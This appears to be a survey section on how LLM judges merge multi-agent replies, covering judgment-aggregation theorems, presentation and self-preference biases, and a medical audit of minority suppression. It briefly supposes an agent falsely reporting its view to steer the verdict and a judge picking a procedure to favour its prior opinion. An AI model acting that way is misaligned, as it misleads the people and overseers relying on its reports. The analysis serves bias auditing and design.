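The votes in the table are enough to prove the theorem for three agents. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many agents support it. "The tests are adequate", "the rollback works" and "the release is not safe" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "the release is safe" as well, which contradicts the third proposition. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "the release is safe", and closure then requires it to accept "the tests are adequate", which contradicts its accepting none of the three.

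The proof extends to any larger odd number of agents by adding pairs in which one agent accepts both conditions and the other rejects both. A group with an even number of agents can split equally over "*P* and *Q*", and it would then have to accept both that proposition and its negation, or accept neither.

Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) describes this theorem as the first in a long series. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), for example, studies when similar results hold for statements about what is possible or necessary.

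### What each procedure gives up

The premise-based procedure votes on the conditions and derives the conclusion from them. In the release case, its result is complete, consistent and deductively closed, but it violates systematicity because two votes out of three establish that the tests are adequate, while two votes out of three for "not safe" have no effect.

The conclusion-based procedure takes a vote only on the conclusion. As *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) defines it, the procedure leaves the premises unspecified, so it gives up completeness. Strictly, it also gives up systematicity, because a majority can decide the conclusion but not a premise. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) says an incomplete result may be enough in law but calls it unacceptable as a general solution.

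The missing premises are a particular problem for a judge that writes prose, because readers expect a reason. The judge contradicts two of the three agents if it writes "not safe, because the tests are inadequate", and also if it blames the rollback instead. An accurate merged answer would have to explain that B and C reached the same verdict for different reasons.

Panels of language models that evaluate texts already use similar rules. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) labels a patient eligible for a clinical trial if at least three of five model judges reach that verdict, and leaves the label undefined if any judge fails to give a usable verdict. List and Pettit would call this a conclusion-based rule, and the label doesn't show whether the judges agreed on why a patient was ineligible. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4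 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 vote on each assertion separately, so the results can contradict one another if the assertions are logically connected.

A merging model may receive no procedure for combining the responses. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) includes five system prompts for a "representative agent" that reads other agents' responses. All five request one conclusion, and some require it to be "coherent" or "consistent", but none specifies whether to settle the premises or count the conclusions. The prompts for the test questions also tell the model not to explain its reason. If the replies formed a discursive dilemma, a reader couldn't tell how the model had resolved it.

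### Who chooses the premises?

Choosing the premise-based procedure still leaves open which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that a group could keep the majority's conclusion and reject one of the majority's premises instead. With the votes in the release case, that gives three consistent merged answers:

| Settled by vote | Inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and rollback | Safety | Tests adequate, rollback works, release safe |
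| Tests and safety | Rollback | Tests adequate, rollback fails, release not safe |
| Rollback and safety | Tests | Tests inadequate, rollback works, release not safe |

Each answer respects two of the majorities and overrides the third, and a judge could present any of the three answers as what most agents believed. Treating safety as a premise settles every question here, but it wouldn't for every set of votes. If most agents held that the tests are inadequate and the release isn't safe, nothing would follow about the rollback.

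List and Pettit argue that nothing independently marks a proposition as a premise, and that people differ over which sorts of propositions matter most. So the tests and the rollback need not be the premises, even if they seem the obvious choice. An engineer might trust the agents' overall sense of whether a release is safe more than their opinions on each component.

Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Each expert's three figures are consistent. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion, but multiplying the first two gives a GDP of only €2,756 billion. If the panel instead uses the medians for GDP and the number of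 workers to calculate output per worker, it gets about €111,500.

Dietrich and List also prove a more general theorem that covers such estimates. When three or more questions are connected, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept every combination of consistent individual judgments
- always return consistent collective judgments
- treat participants equally
- favour neither of two competing sets of judgments when the group divides between them
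- decide each question only from the judgments on that question
- keep its result when another participant adopts that result as their own view

They suggest settling premises first when it is clear which quantities depend on which, but they warn that complex systems such as the economy may have no clear division.

A merging model's answer will still depend partly on framing if the model accepts every consistent set of replies, treats the agents alike and returns complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. Under these conditions it must violate systematicity, so some propositions have a different role from others, and someone has to assign the roles. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, studied rules whose results stay the same when someone restates the problem in different but equivalent terms. They found that such rules exist but have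 undesirable consequences, including a failure of anonymity (treating the agents alike), unless the group may leave some judgments open.

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, examines how a person who sets a group's agenda (the propositions it considers) can influence the outcome without changing anyone's opinion. The two central requirements for preventing this are that the group decides each proposition separately and that it respects any consensus, including one that its members' views only imply. Dietrich proves that for almost all agendas, only a dictatorial rule meets both. A synthesising judge usually chooses the sub-questions and writes the answer, so nobody else checks that choice.

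People are also inconsistent about which procedure they prefer. In two experiments, Bonnefon found that framing the judgments positively or negatively could reverse participants' preference and greatly change the collective verdict they endorsed. A model that chooses a procedure while reading the replies might be similarly inconsistent, though these experiments tested only people.

Developers should therefore fix the procedure and disclose it before the judge reads any replies. A judge that already knows the replies can work out which procedure leads to which answer, and may choose the one that supports its prior opinion. For the release, developers could instruct the judge to decide on the tests and the rollback separately, derive the safety verdict from those two decisions, and report any conflict with the agents' own verdicts. This doesn't make the choice of premises neutral, but it prevents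 the judge from choosing them to support its prior opinion.

Disclosing the procedure to users doesn't require disclosing it to the agents before they reply. Under the premise-based procedure, Agent B could get its preferred verdict by falsely reporting that the tests are inadequate. The vote on the tests would then go 2 to 1 the other way, and the judge would conclude that the release isn't safe. Dietrich and List show that a rule that accepts every consistent combination of views can prevent such manipulation only if it decides each question solely from the views on that question. The premise-based procedure doesn't decide the conclusion this way. The risk seems greatest when a developer has instructed the agents to argue for a side.

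### Other ways out

Many replies to the theorem focus on systematicity. List and Pettit call it a demanding condition, and Dietrich and List question why a verdict on GDP should ignore the experts' views on the quantities that determine it. The premise-based procedure is one way to relax systematicity. Another is to choose the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest total disagreements with the agents' sets. In the release case, adopting any one agent's full set of answers produces four disagreements with the others, while answering "no" to everything produces five. The rule therefore produces a three-way tie and needs a separate tie-breaker.

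A group can also suspend judgment. List and Pettit describe a rule that accepts a proposition only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it, where *k* is the number of propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one. This guarantees consistency but not completeness. The release case has three propositions, so the threshold is more than two thirds, and two votes out of three are not enough. The judge would report that the agents had settled nothing, which would describe their votes fairly but give little help to a company that has to decide by Friday. List and Pettit have the same reservation about requiring unanimity, which would leave most groups unable to act.

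Language models may not suspend judgment even when they should. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested model judges on claims with conflicting evidence from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. When the judges could answer only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", a single judge took a side in 84.0% of these cases, and a majority vote of three judges did so in 88.7%. A second dataset showed no such increase from voting. Adding a verdict for conflicting evidence did not fully solve the problem, as the panel still took a side in 27 AVeriTeC cases. In 13 of these, two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side. Developers who want a panel to be able to suspend judgment therefore also need a rule for when only one judge does so.

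The remaining practical options are to restrict the inputs or to stop treating the agents equally. Majority voting produces no contradiction if a single ordering of the agents puts each proposition's supporters on one side and its opponents on the other. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but language models can also converge on a wrong answer, as Du and colleagues' debates showed. Alternatively, the system can adopt all of one designated agent's views, which makes the result as consistent as that agent but gives the other agents no influence.

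### Limits of the theorem

The release votes are an illustration. Published measurements of how often language-model agents produce this pattern are hard to find. Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one case of their general problem, and List calls the findings significant for such systems in an LMU news article, *How groups make good decisions* (2026). Neither source reports a test on language models. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) concerns panels of evaluators and distinguishes judgment aggregation from its own problem.

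*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) applies Arrow's theorem, a result about combining people's rankings of options. It treats the agents' solutions as preferences and infers that no optimal way of deciding exists. This conclusion is too strong for questions with a right answer. Arrow's theorem limits which fairness conditions a rule for combining rankings can meet together, but one procedure can still be more accurate than another.

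List and Pettit's theorem also doesn't cover degrees of confidence. Suppose A gives both conditions a 90% chance, while B and C each give one condition 90% and the other 30%, but doubt different conditions. All three treat the conditions as independent. Averaging the conditions first gives the release a 49% chance of being safe, while averaging the agents' conclusions gives 45%. The order of the steps still matters, but it now produces a four-point gap instead of a contradiction. Kostka and Chudziak, in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, propose a scheme for language models in which a critic combines the agents' probabilities and each agent moves towards the result only as far as its information allows. If an agent still differs from the result, the gap can show that the agent lacks information, such as recent data, and that further discussion won't help. They worked through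 two formal scenarios without running any language models.

A more basic limit is that the theorem treats every judgment as a vote, whatever evidence supports it. If B attached a log of a failed rollback and A only asserted that rollbacks usually work, the table would look the same. A judge that can read the log, or run the rollback itself, does more than aggregate votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a system built on this idea, which removes duplicate reasoning and then examines the evidence where the agents diverge.

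In the release case, one such check removes the dilemma. If the rollback fails, the release isn't safe, whatever the agents think of the tests. If it works and B accepts the result, B's verdict changes to "safe", and both procedures then give a 2 to 1 majority for release.

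## Do order, repetition, style and source labels sway the judge?

Even a judge that examines the evidence receives it in a particular order and wording, often with the agents' names attached. In the release case, the failed payment test could come first or last in the prompt. Agent D could report it in a terse log or a polished paragraph, and the prompt could label the agent "D" or use the name of a well-known model. The payment code is the same in every version, so a judge whose answer depends on these details has a presentation bias.

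An auditor can look for each bias with a paired test, which changes one feature of the prompt and keeps everything else the same.

| Bias | What sways the judge | Paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A reply's place in the prompt | Reverse the order of the replies |
| Frequency | How many replies repeat an answer | Show each distinct answer once |
| Style | Wording, length or formatting | Rewrite all replies in one plain style |
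| Identity | The name or role attached to a reply | Remove the names or swap them |
| Self-preference | The reply comes from the judge's own model or a related one | Give the same replies to judges from other model families |

The tests for frequency and style can remove evidence along with the bias. If three agents reached an answer independently, their agreement is some evidence for it, and showing the judge the answer only once removes that evidence. Adding an exact copy of one reply is a cleaner test of frequency bias, because a copy contains nothing new. Rewriting a reply to change its style can drop or soften a claim, so the auditor has to check that the content is unchanged.

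### Order

Some judges follow the order of the answers more than their content. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) choose the better of two answers to each of 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Across all judges, the first answer won about 78% of the time.

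Random variation alone can't explain a rate above 50%. If a judge ignores the order and picks a given answer with probability *p* on each run, two independent runs name different winners with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The panel's rate was higher, so order must have influenced the verdicts. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

A common remedy is to run both orders and count a reversed pair as a tie. Awuni and colleagues did this, but they point out that it also discards any real preference the judge had in the pairs that reversed. The remedy doesn't carry over to a judge that writes, because two merged answers have no average. A developer can randomise the order so that no agent always benefits, but each user still receives an answer that depends on one arbitrary order. (Order can also affect whose views appear in summaries of public opinion,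 which a later section covers.)

### Debates and meta-judges

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether biases grow or shrink when several models judge together. The judges scored two answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer won. The researchers used 480 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 439 pairs with human preference labels. They changed the prompt and measured the consistency rate, which is the share of pairs whose verdict stayed the same. The four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model) had consistency rates of 69% to 88% when judging alone.

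In the debate version, a critic challenged the judge's verdict and the judge could then revise its scores, for up to three rounds. In the meta-judge version, two to four models judged independently, and a meta-judge, often one of the same models, gave the final verdict by either selecting one of their judgments or writing its own after reading them all. The table shows the average change in consistency compared with a single judge, in percentage points.

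| Change to the prompt | Debate, after one round | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the two answers (position bias) | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Lengthen the second answer (verbosity bias) | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Add that most people prefer one answer (bandwagon bias) | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Have the judge reason through the task first (chain-of-thought bias) | −11.1 | −2.0 |

One round of debate made the judges much less consistent, and further rounds barely helped. The prompts encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which may explain part of the drop. The meta-judges were on average only 1.4 points less consistent than single judges, and reversing the answers affected them no more than it affected single judges. The last row is harder to interpret as a bias, because a judge that reasons first may change its verdict for the better.

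In their introduction, Ma and colleagues report that a meta-judge reduced bias substantially more when it wrote a new judgment than when it selected an existing one, but their own statistical test gives weaker support. Writing was only 0.4 points more consistent on average, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). With four judgments to read, the writing meta-judges were about 2.7 points more consistent than single judges when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on the pairs with human labels. The 2.7-point gain was the only significant improvement among 24 comparisons, and its *p*-value was 0.046, so it may be a chance result. The study is modest evidence that synthesis can help, and better evidence that writing a new verdict need not add bias.

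Ma and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers under evaluation but shuffled the judgments that the meta-judge read, so their study doesn't show whether the order of those judgments matters. The meta-judge also produced a pair of scores with reasons, which leaves less room for bias than a merged answer.

Ma and colleagues also tested a model modified with PINE, a method that removes sensitivity to the order of the answers. With the PINE model as critic, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on MT-Bench reached 83.1% after three rounds, compared with 64.8% when the critic was an unmodified copy of GPT-4o-mini. But the PINE model had little effect when it supplied one of the judgments to a meta-judge, and meta-judges that selected a single judgment chose its judgment less often than chance. It was an older model, so its explanations may have been less convincing.

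### Repetition and style

In Lee and colleagues' study of 220 mathematics problems, voting missed many available correct answers. The study also tested the effects of frequency and style. It used four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GLM-Z1-9B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. The models in each group of three both wrote and judged the solutions.

To control frequency bias, the researchers kept one solution for each distinct answer. To control style bias, they had a model rewrite every solution in plain prose while preserving its length, reasoning, equations and answer. One problem was to count the ways to divide a 20 × 24 rectangle into 4 × 5 rectangles. A correct solution with headings and bullet points reached 6, while another reached 1 because of a false claim that only a regular grid was possible. The rewrites looked more alike, and the second still contained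 the false claim.

With frequency already balanced, rewriting raised the judges' accuracy in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and model group, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. The changes ranged from −2.8 to +5.7 points and averaged about +1.4. The 12 combinations share problems and models, so they are not independent. Still, the result suggests some judges were responding to style.

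Neither control was complete. The prompt listed the answers from most to least common, so a judge that favoured the first answer would still have favoured the most popular one. Rewriting the solutions in plain prose also didn't make them anonymous. A simple classifier that saw only formatting identified which of three models had written a solution for 94.1% of the originals and 72.2% of the rewrites. When it used three-character sequences instead, it was right for 91.9% of the rewrites.

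Lee and colleagues then used frequency bias to test how firmly a judge held its decision. They showed the judge its chosen answer once and the strongest rival twice, and compared this method with three other ways of asking again.

| Second prompt | Wrong decisions changed | Right decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt again | 44.2% | 11.7% |
| Reversed order | 48.3% | 14.0% |
| Rival shown twice, exact copy | 56.2% | 18.9% |
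| Rival shown twice, two different solutions | 59.8% | 19.1% |

The first row is the baseline, because the judges changed many decisions even when the prompt stayed the same. Reversing the order added only 4.1 points for wrong decisions and 2.3 for right ones. An exact copy of the rival added 12.0 and 7.2 points, so repetition swayed these judges more than order did. The last row has slightly higher rates, but the second solution also gave the judge new reasoning.

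The order effect is much smaller than the one Awuni and colleagues found. Their judges compared open-ended answers, while a judge of mathematics can check the steps, so the order of the answers may affect its verdict less.

Lee and colleagues favour showing judges two different rival solutions because this produces the widest gap between how often wrong and right decisions change, at 40.7 points compared with 32.5 when the prompt is repeated. A change is weaker evidence of error with rival solutions, though, because wrong decisions changed 3.1 times as often as right ones, compared with 3.8 times for the repeated prompt. Right decisions survived the rival solutions 2.0 times as often as wrong ones, compared with 1.6 times for the repeated prompt, so keeping a decision is stronger evidence that it was right.

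### Hold and support counts

Lee and colleagues built a procedure for choosing the final answer around this test.

1. If all three models most often reached the same answer, the system returns it.
2. Otherwise, the system shows each judge one rewritten solution per answer, for up to four answers. If all three judges choose the same answer, the system returns it.
3. If they disagree, each judge decides again after seeing its own choice once and the most common rival twice. If no second solution exists for the rival, the system reverses the order instead.
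4. For each answer *a*, the system computes a hold count *H*(*a*), the number of judges that chose *a* both times, and a support count *S*(*a*), the number that chose *a* the second time. With *J* judges, it returns *a* if *H*(*a*) > 0 and *S*(*a*) > *J*/2.

If no answer meets both conditions, the system returns the majority choice from step 2. If there was no majority, it returns the answer with the most votes across both rounds.

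Suppose two judges first choose 1 in the rectangle problem and the third chooses 6. In the second round, one of the first two switches to 6 and the others keep their choices. The answer 6 then has *H* = 1 and *S* = 2, while 1 has *H* = 1 and *S* = 1, so the system returns 6, overruling the first-round majority. The switch alone would be weak evidence for 6, because that judge had just seen 6 twice. The hold condition requires at least one judge to have kept 6 when its rival had the advantage.

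The results support using both counts. When the judges disagreed, answers with majority support and at least one hold were correct 49.1% of the time. That rate was 18.1% for answers with majority support but no hold, and 23.5% for answers with a hold but no majority support.

The next table gives the final accuracy, averaged over the three benchmarks. "Best single model" means the most accurate of the three models, chosen in hindsight, with its answer decided by a vote over its own repeated solutions.

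| Models | Majority vote | Best single model | Lee and colleagues' procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Phi, GLM | 71.8% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen, Phi, Nemotron | 74.4% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| Qwen, GLM, Nemotron | 70.1% | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| Phi, GLM, Nemotron | 72.1% | 74.0% | 78.3% |

The procedure also used slightly less text per problem than the methods it beat. It recovered 53.6% of the correct answers that majority voting had missed and kept 98.4% of those that voting had chosen.

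Only part of the improvement comes from handling bias. On problems the first step didn't resolve, accuracy was 63.4% with the rewriting and 61.3% without it. On problems where the judges disagreed, accuracy was 41.6% when they saw the rival twice, 39.2% when they saw the same prompt again and 37.6% with no second round. Much of the rest presumably comes from having judges read the reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also replaced the final decision in multi-agent debate and Mixture-of-Agents with their procedure and reported higher accuracy in both. But the procedure returns one of the existing answers and doesn't change the writing. It has no obvious equivalent for replies that a program can't sort into distinct answers, such as four opinions on a release.

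### Names and labels

A label can change a judge's rating of identical content. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients and had each choose 20. The same models then rated these selections. Because they had all chosen from the same sentences, no model could recognise its own selection by its writing style.

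The researchers told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of its true source. On a seven-point scale, the "your own" label raised the average score by 0.43 relative to the other label. The true source had no significant effect. All ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave higher scores under the "your own" label. Compared with unlabelled selections, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the latter. The effect was smaller for research proposals, at about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the "your own" label slightly lowered their feasibility scores.

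This is a concern for the versions of llm-council that give the chairman each model's name, because the chairman's model may also have written one of the replies. Chae and colleagues didn't name any model, though, so their experiment doesn't show how seeing its own name in a list affects a judge's decision. A real name can also have a reputation. They cite an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge.

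Labels seem to have a different effect on agents that revise their own answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates between copies of one model. When two agents disagreed, the researchers measured how often an agent adopted the other's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). They write the difference between the two rates as

Δ = (belief difference + identity bias) / total belief weight.

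The belief difference is how much more the agent already believed the other answer than its own. The identity bias is the extra weight the agent gives an answer because the prompt attributes that answer to a peer. Removing the labels "self" and "peer" should remove the identity bias, so the change in Δ measures it. For Qwen2.5-32B on the MMLU exam, Δ fell from 0.608 to 0.024, so the labels had made the agent give up its own answer far more often. Most of the models Choi and colleagues tested deferred to peers in this way, although Mistral 7B favoured its own answers on school mathematics.

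The judges in Chae et al. favoured work labelled as their own, while the debaters in Choi et al. mostly deferred to others. The studies used different models and tasks, so the difference between judging and debating may not be the only cause. A developer can't assume that labels always bias a model in the same direction.

Removing labels from only part of a system may not be enough. Juergen Dietrich (not the Dietrich who studied judgment aggregation) tested this in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), using TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three agents, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, score each statement. If they disagree, they read one another's scores and reasons and may revise. The agents can see model names in a fact-checker's report before they first score, and in the other agents' replies before they revise. The study covered 30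 statements, with five runs for each. Three set-ups used only Claude, only Gemini or only GPT agents, and a fourth used a mixture.

Dietrich measured how far the agents moved towards one another's scores, and subtracted the result without names from the result with names. Hiding names only in the replies made almost no difference, with effects between −0.018 and +0.003. Hiding them in both places gave +0.030 for Claude, +0.037 for Gemini, +0.087 for GPT and −0.031 for the mixture. Dietrich concludes that the two routes have opposite effects, that partial anonymisation conceals this, and that mixed teams are more robust.

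The data don't establish this. None of the effects reached statistical significance, as Dietrich acknowledges. Each test had its own run with every name visible, and the results of these runs differed by 0.009 to 0.062 even though the conditions were identical. For Gemini and the mixed team, that difference was larger than the supposed effect of names. TRUST also takes the median of the final scores, so the study tests the agents and not a synthesising judge. Its practical advice is still sensible, because a judge may learn an agent's name from a quoted reply even if the developer removed it from the heading.

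A label can also name a role, such as "security specialist". The next section covers deference to such roles.

### Does a judge favour its own model?

Even without labels, a judge may prefer replies from its own model or a related one. This bias is hard to measure because the preferred reply may actually be better.

Awuni and colleagues show how much the method matters. The obvious approach is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen answers by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no favouritism. But Qwen produced the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so the measure mostly reflected quality. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same family's answers:

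lift = (support from the family's own judge) − (average support from the other judges).

Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6 points for Yi (49.7% and 42.1%), 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The lift persisted when the researchers used human ratings to control for quality, although the human raters often disagreed.

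Familiar wording may partly explain why judges prefer answers from their own model family. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in its own family's answers as in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the statistical effect of shared family fell by 61%. They describe this as an association and don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

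Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attribute most reported self-preference to uncertainty. A model that got a question wrong is often bad at judging answers to it, and may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. They therefore compared the judge's probability of voting for its own wrong answer with its probability of voting for another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, which was 7.6 points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers. But Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior replies to general instructions by 22.9 points. In repeats of four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. Roytburg and colleagues also report that uncertainty explains 89.6% of self-preference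 on average, but their abstract uses that figure for a different quantity, so the loss of significance is the safer finding.

Chae and colleagues likewise found no general self-preference in unlabelled selections once they had controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was. Their task removed differences in wording, and Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that these differences may cause much of the self-preference, so the studies are compatible. Judges probably do favour related models in ordinary text, but the effect is modest and varies by model, and simple comparisons overstate it. A simple precaution for developers is to use a judge from a model family that supplied none of the replies.

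### What a changed decision proves

All these paired tests need repeated runs of the original prompt as a baseline. Ma and colleagues compare a verdict on the original prompt with one on the changed prompt, so their consistency rates also reflect any changes that would have occurred if the original prompt had been run again.

Subtracting the baseline isn't always enough. Suppose the judge recommends release with probability *p* under the original prompt and *q* under the changed one. Two runs of the original prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). One run of each prompt disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The second rate exceeds the first by

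(*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

This is zero whenever *p* is one half, whatever *q* is. If reversing the replies raises the chance of recommending release from 50% to 90%, the rate of disagreement stays at 50% and the test misses the effect. Presentation could easily change a decision this close, so an auditor should compare how often the judge gives each answer under each prompt, as well as counting how often its answer changes.

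For the release case, the auditor could have the judge merge the same four replies 20 times in each order. If the judge recommends release 12 times in one order and 13 times in the other, the test shows no sign of position bias. A result of 18 and 6 would be hard to explain by chance. The same comparison works for other features of the merged answer. Switching off the randomness in the model's output doesn't replace these repeats, because a judge near a tie may react to any small edit. The auditor would then need to compare the effect of reversing the order with the effect of harmless edits, such as different spacing.

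A reliable difference between the two prompts proves that presentation affected the judge, but neither a difference nor a stable choice shows which answer is right. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the judges' first choices were correct 30.3% of the time when they disagreed. Even the choices that passed the hardest test, seeing the rival twice, were correct only 46.9% of the time.

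## How often does synthesis overrule a correct minority?

Testing whether a judge discards correct answers requires questions with an answer key and a record of each agent's view before the judge merges them. The largest such test, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, used an audit method called MedAgentAudit to examine six systems in which several agents work on a medical question.

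### How MedAgentAudit works

Five of the six systems have a judge, and the sixth, ReConcile, takes a vote weighted by the agents' confidence. In ColaCare and MedAgents, agents with medical specialties analyse the question, a "meta-agent" merges their views into a report, and the agents review it. This repeats until they all accept the report or reach a limit on rounds. In MAC, several general medical experts discuss the question until a supervisor finds a consensus. HealthcareAgent produces a preliminary analysis, has safety reviewers check it, and then writes the final response. MDAgents gives easy questions to a single agent and harder ones to a group of experts or several teams.

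The researchers gave each system 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six datasets, three with text only and three with medical images. They tested four models on each type of question, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. In each run, a single model played every role. This produced 14,400 cases from only 600 different questions.

GPT-5.2 read 720 logs from earlier runs and described the errors it found. Clinical experts reduced these descriptions to a list of ten failure types, then labelled 360 other logs and found no failures outside the list. In the main study, Gemini 3 Flash acted as the auditor. At fixed steps in each run, it read the record so far and decided whether a given failure had occurred. It passed nothing back to the agents.

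| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Misreading or inventing facts | 16.63% |
| Reading the question | Ignoring the image or other required input | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Assigning roles that don't fit the question | 22.71% |
| Discussion | Giving generic replies in a specialist role | 42.73% |
| Discussion | Repeating initial views | 98.42% |
| Discussion | Leaving conflicts unresolved | 9.33% |
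| Synthesis and decision | Minority suppression | 5.11% |
| Synthesis and decision | Authority bias | 28.76% |
| Synthesis and decision | Contradiction neglect | 5.48% |
| Synthesis and decision | Reversing an earlier round without new information | 18.53% |

A case counts once for each type of failure, however often that failure occurs. Agents repeated their initial views at least once in almost every case, so their agreement after discussion often added little evidence beyond their earlier agreement.

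### Outvoted agents

Minority suppression occurs when a synthesis or decision step overrules a correct minority view. In one case, three agents examined a radiology image. The radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles, but the other two read them as normal, and the judge kept the majority's answer.

The auditor flagged minority suppression in 514 of 10,056 cases. The total is below 14,400 mainly because the researchers excluded ReConcile and the questions that MDAgents had given to a single agent. They excluded ReConcile because it decides by vote, which leaves no written explanation to audit. But a vote can also overrule a correct minority, so the study doesn't show whether synthesis does so more often.

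Across all the datasets and models, ReConcile answered 73.6% of the questions correctly, and the five systems with a judge ranged from 70.2% to 74.3%. A single model working alone reached 73.7%. The comparison is rough because the systems differ in many other ways, but it shows no clear loss of accuracy from having a judge.

Suppression varied more between models than between most of the systems.

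| Model | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.13% | 2.76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.82% | 4.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (text), GLM-4.6V (images) | 5.63% | 5.59% |
| Qwen-3 (text), Qwen-3VL (images) | 7.37% | 9.95% |

Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest rates, but it was also the auditor, so it may have been more lenient with its own reasoning. It was the most accurate model on the hardest text dataset, which would have left it fewer wrong majorities to follow. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

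### Authority bias and contradiction neglect

Authority bias occurs when the judge accepts a reply because of who wrote it, without checking the claim against the case. In one disagreement about a CT scan of the pelvis, two specialists kept answer A in the second round, but the judge chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" supported it. In the ventricle case, by contrast, the judge ignored a radiology agent. Authority bias can therefore help a minority as well as suppress it, whether or not the minority is right.

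The auditor flagged authority bias in 41% to 48% of cases in the image datasets and in less than 25% in each text dataset. By system, the rate ranged from 10.61% for HealthcareAgent to 49.44% for MedAgents. MAC's agents are all general medical experts, so specialist titles are unlikely to explain its rate of 25.18%. The study's definition of authority bias covers a preference for long replies full of technical terms as well as deference to an agent's identity, and that preference may account for some of MAC's flags.

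Contradiction neglect occurs when a judge overlooks a conflict between the agents' reasons, usually because their answers match. In one case, three specialists all chose option E but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The judge described the differences as terminology and didn't determine which rule was correct. Someone who checked only the chosen option would miss this problem, and a reader of the report would think that three specialists had confirmed the same reasoning.

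### Are judges worse in later rounds?

All three failures were more common after the first round. Minority suppression occurred in 3.75% of first-round syntheses and 3.81% of first-round decisions, and its rate at the later steps was between 17.42% and 18.75%. The other two failures increased from one synthesis step to the next.

| Failure | First synthesis | Second synthesis | Third synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
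| Minority suppression | 3.75% | 17.42% | 18.75% |
| Authority bias | 35.30% | 63.23% | 68.75% |
| Contradiction neglect | 3.39% | 53.23% | 69.79% |

The later rounds contain a different mix of cases, so these increases don't show that judges get worse with each round. ColaCare, MAC and MedAgents start another round only if the agents still disagree or reject the report. Only 545 of the 7,185 cases in these systems went beyond the first round. A judge can't overrule a minority when the agents all agree, so removing the undisputed cases raises the suppression rate even if the judge's behaviour stays the same.

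The published totals are also consistent with the opposite trend. The auditor flagged suppression in 180 of 4,802 first-round syntheses, and 310 cases went on to a second synthesis. If nearly all of the 180 flags came from those 310 cases, their suppression rate fell from about 58% in the first round to 17.42% in the second. If none did, their rate rose from zero. A fair test would compare the first and second syntheses of the same cases.

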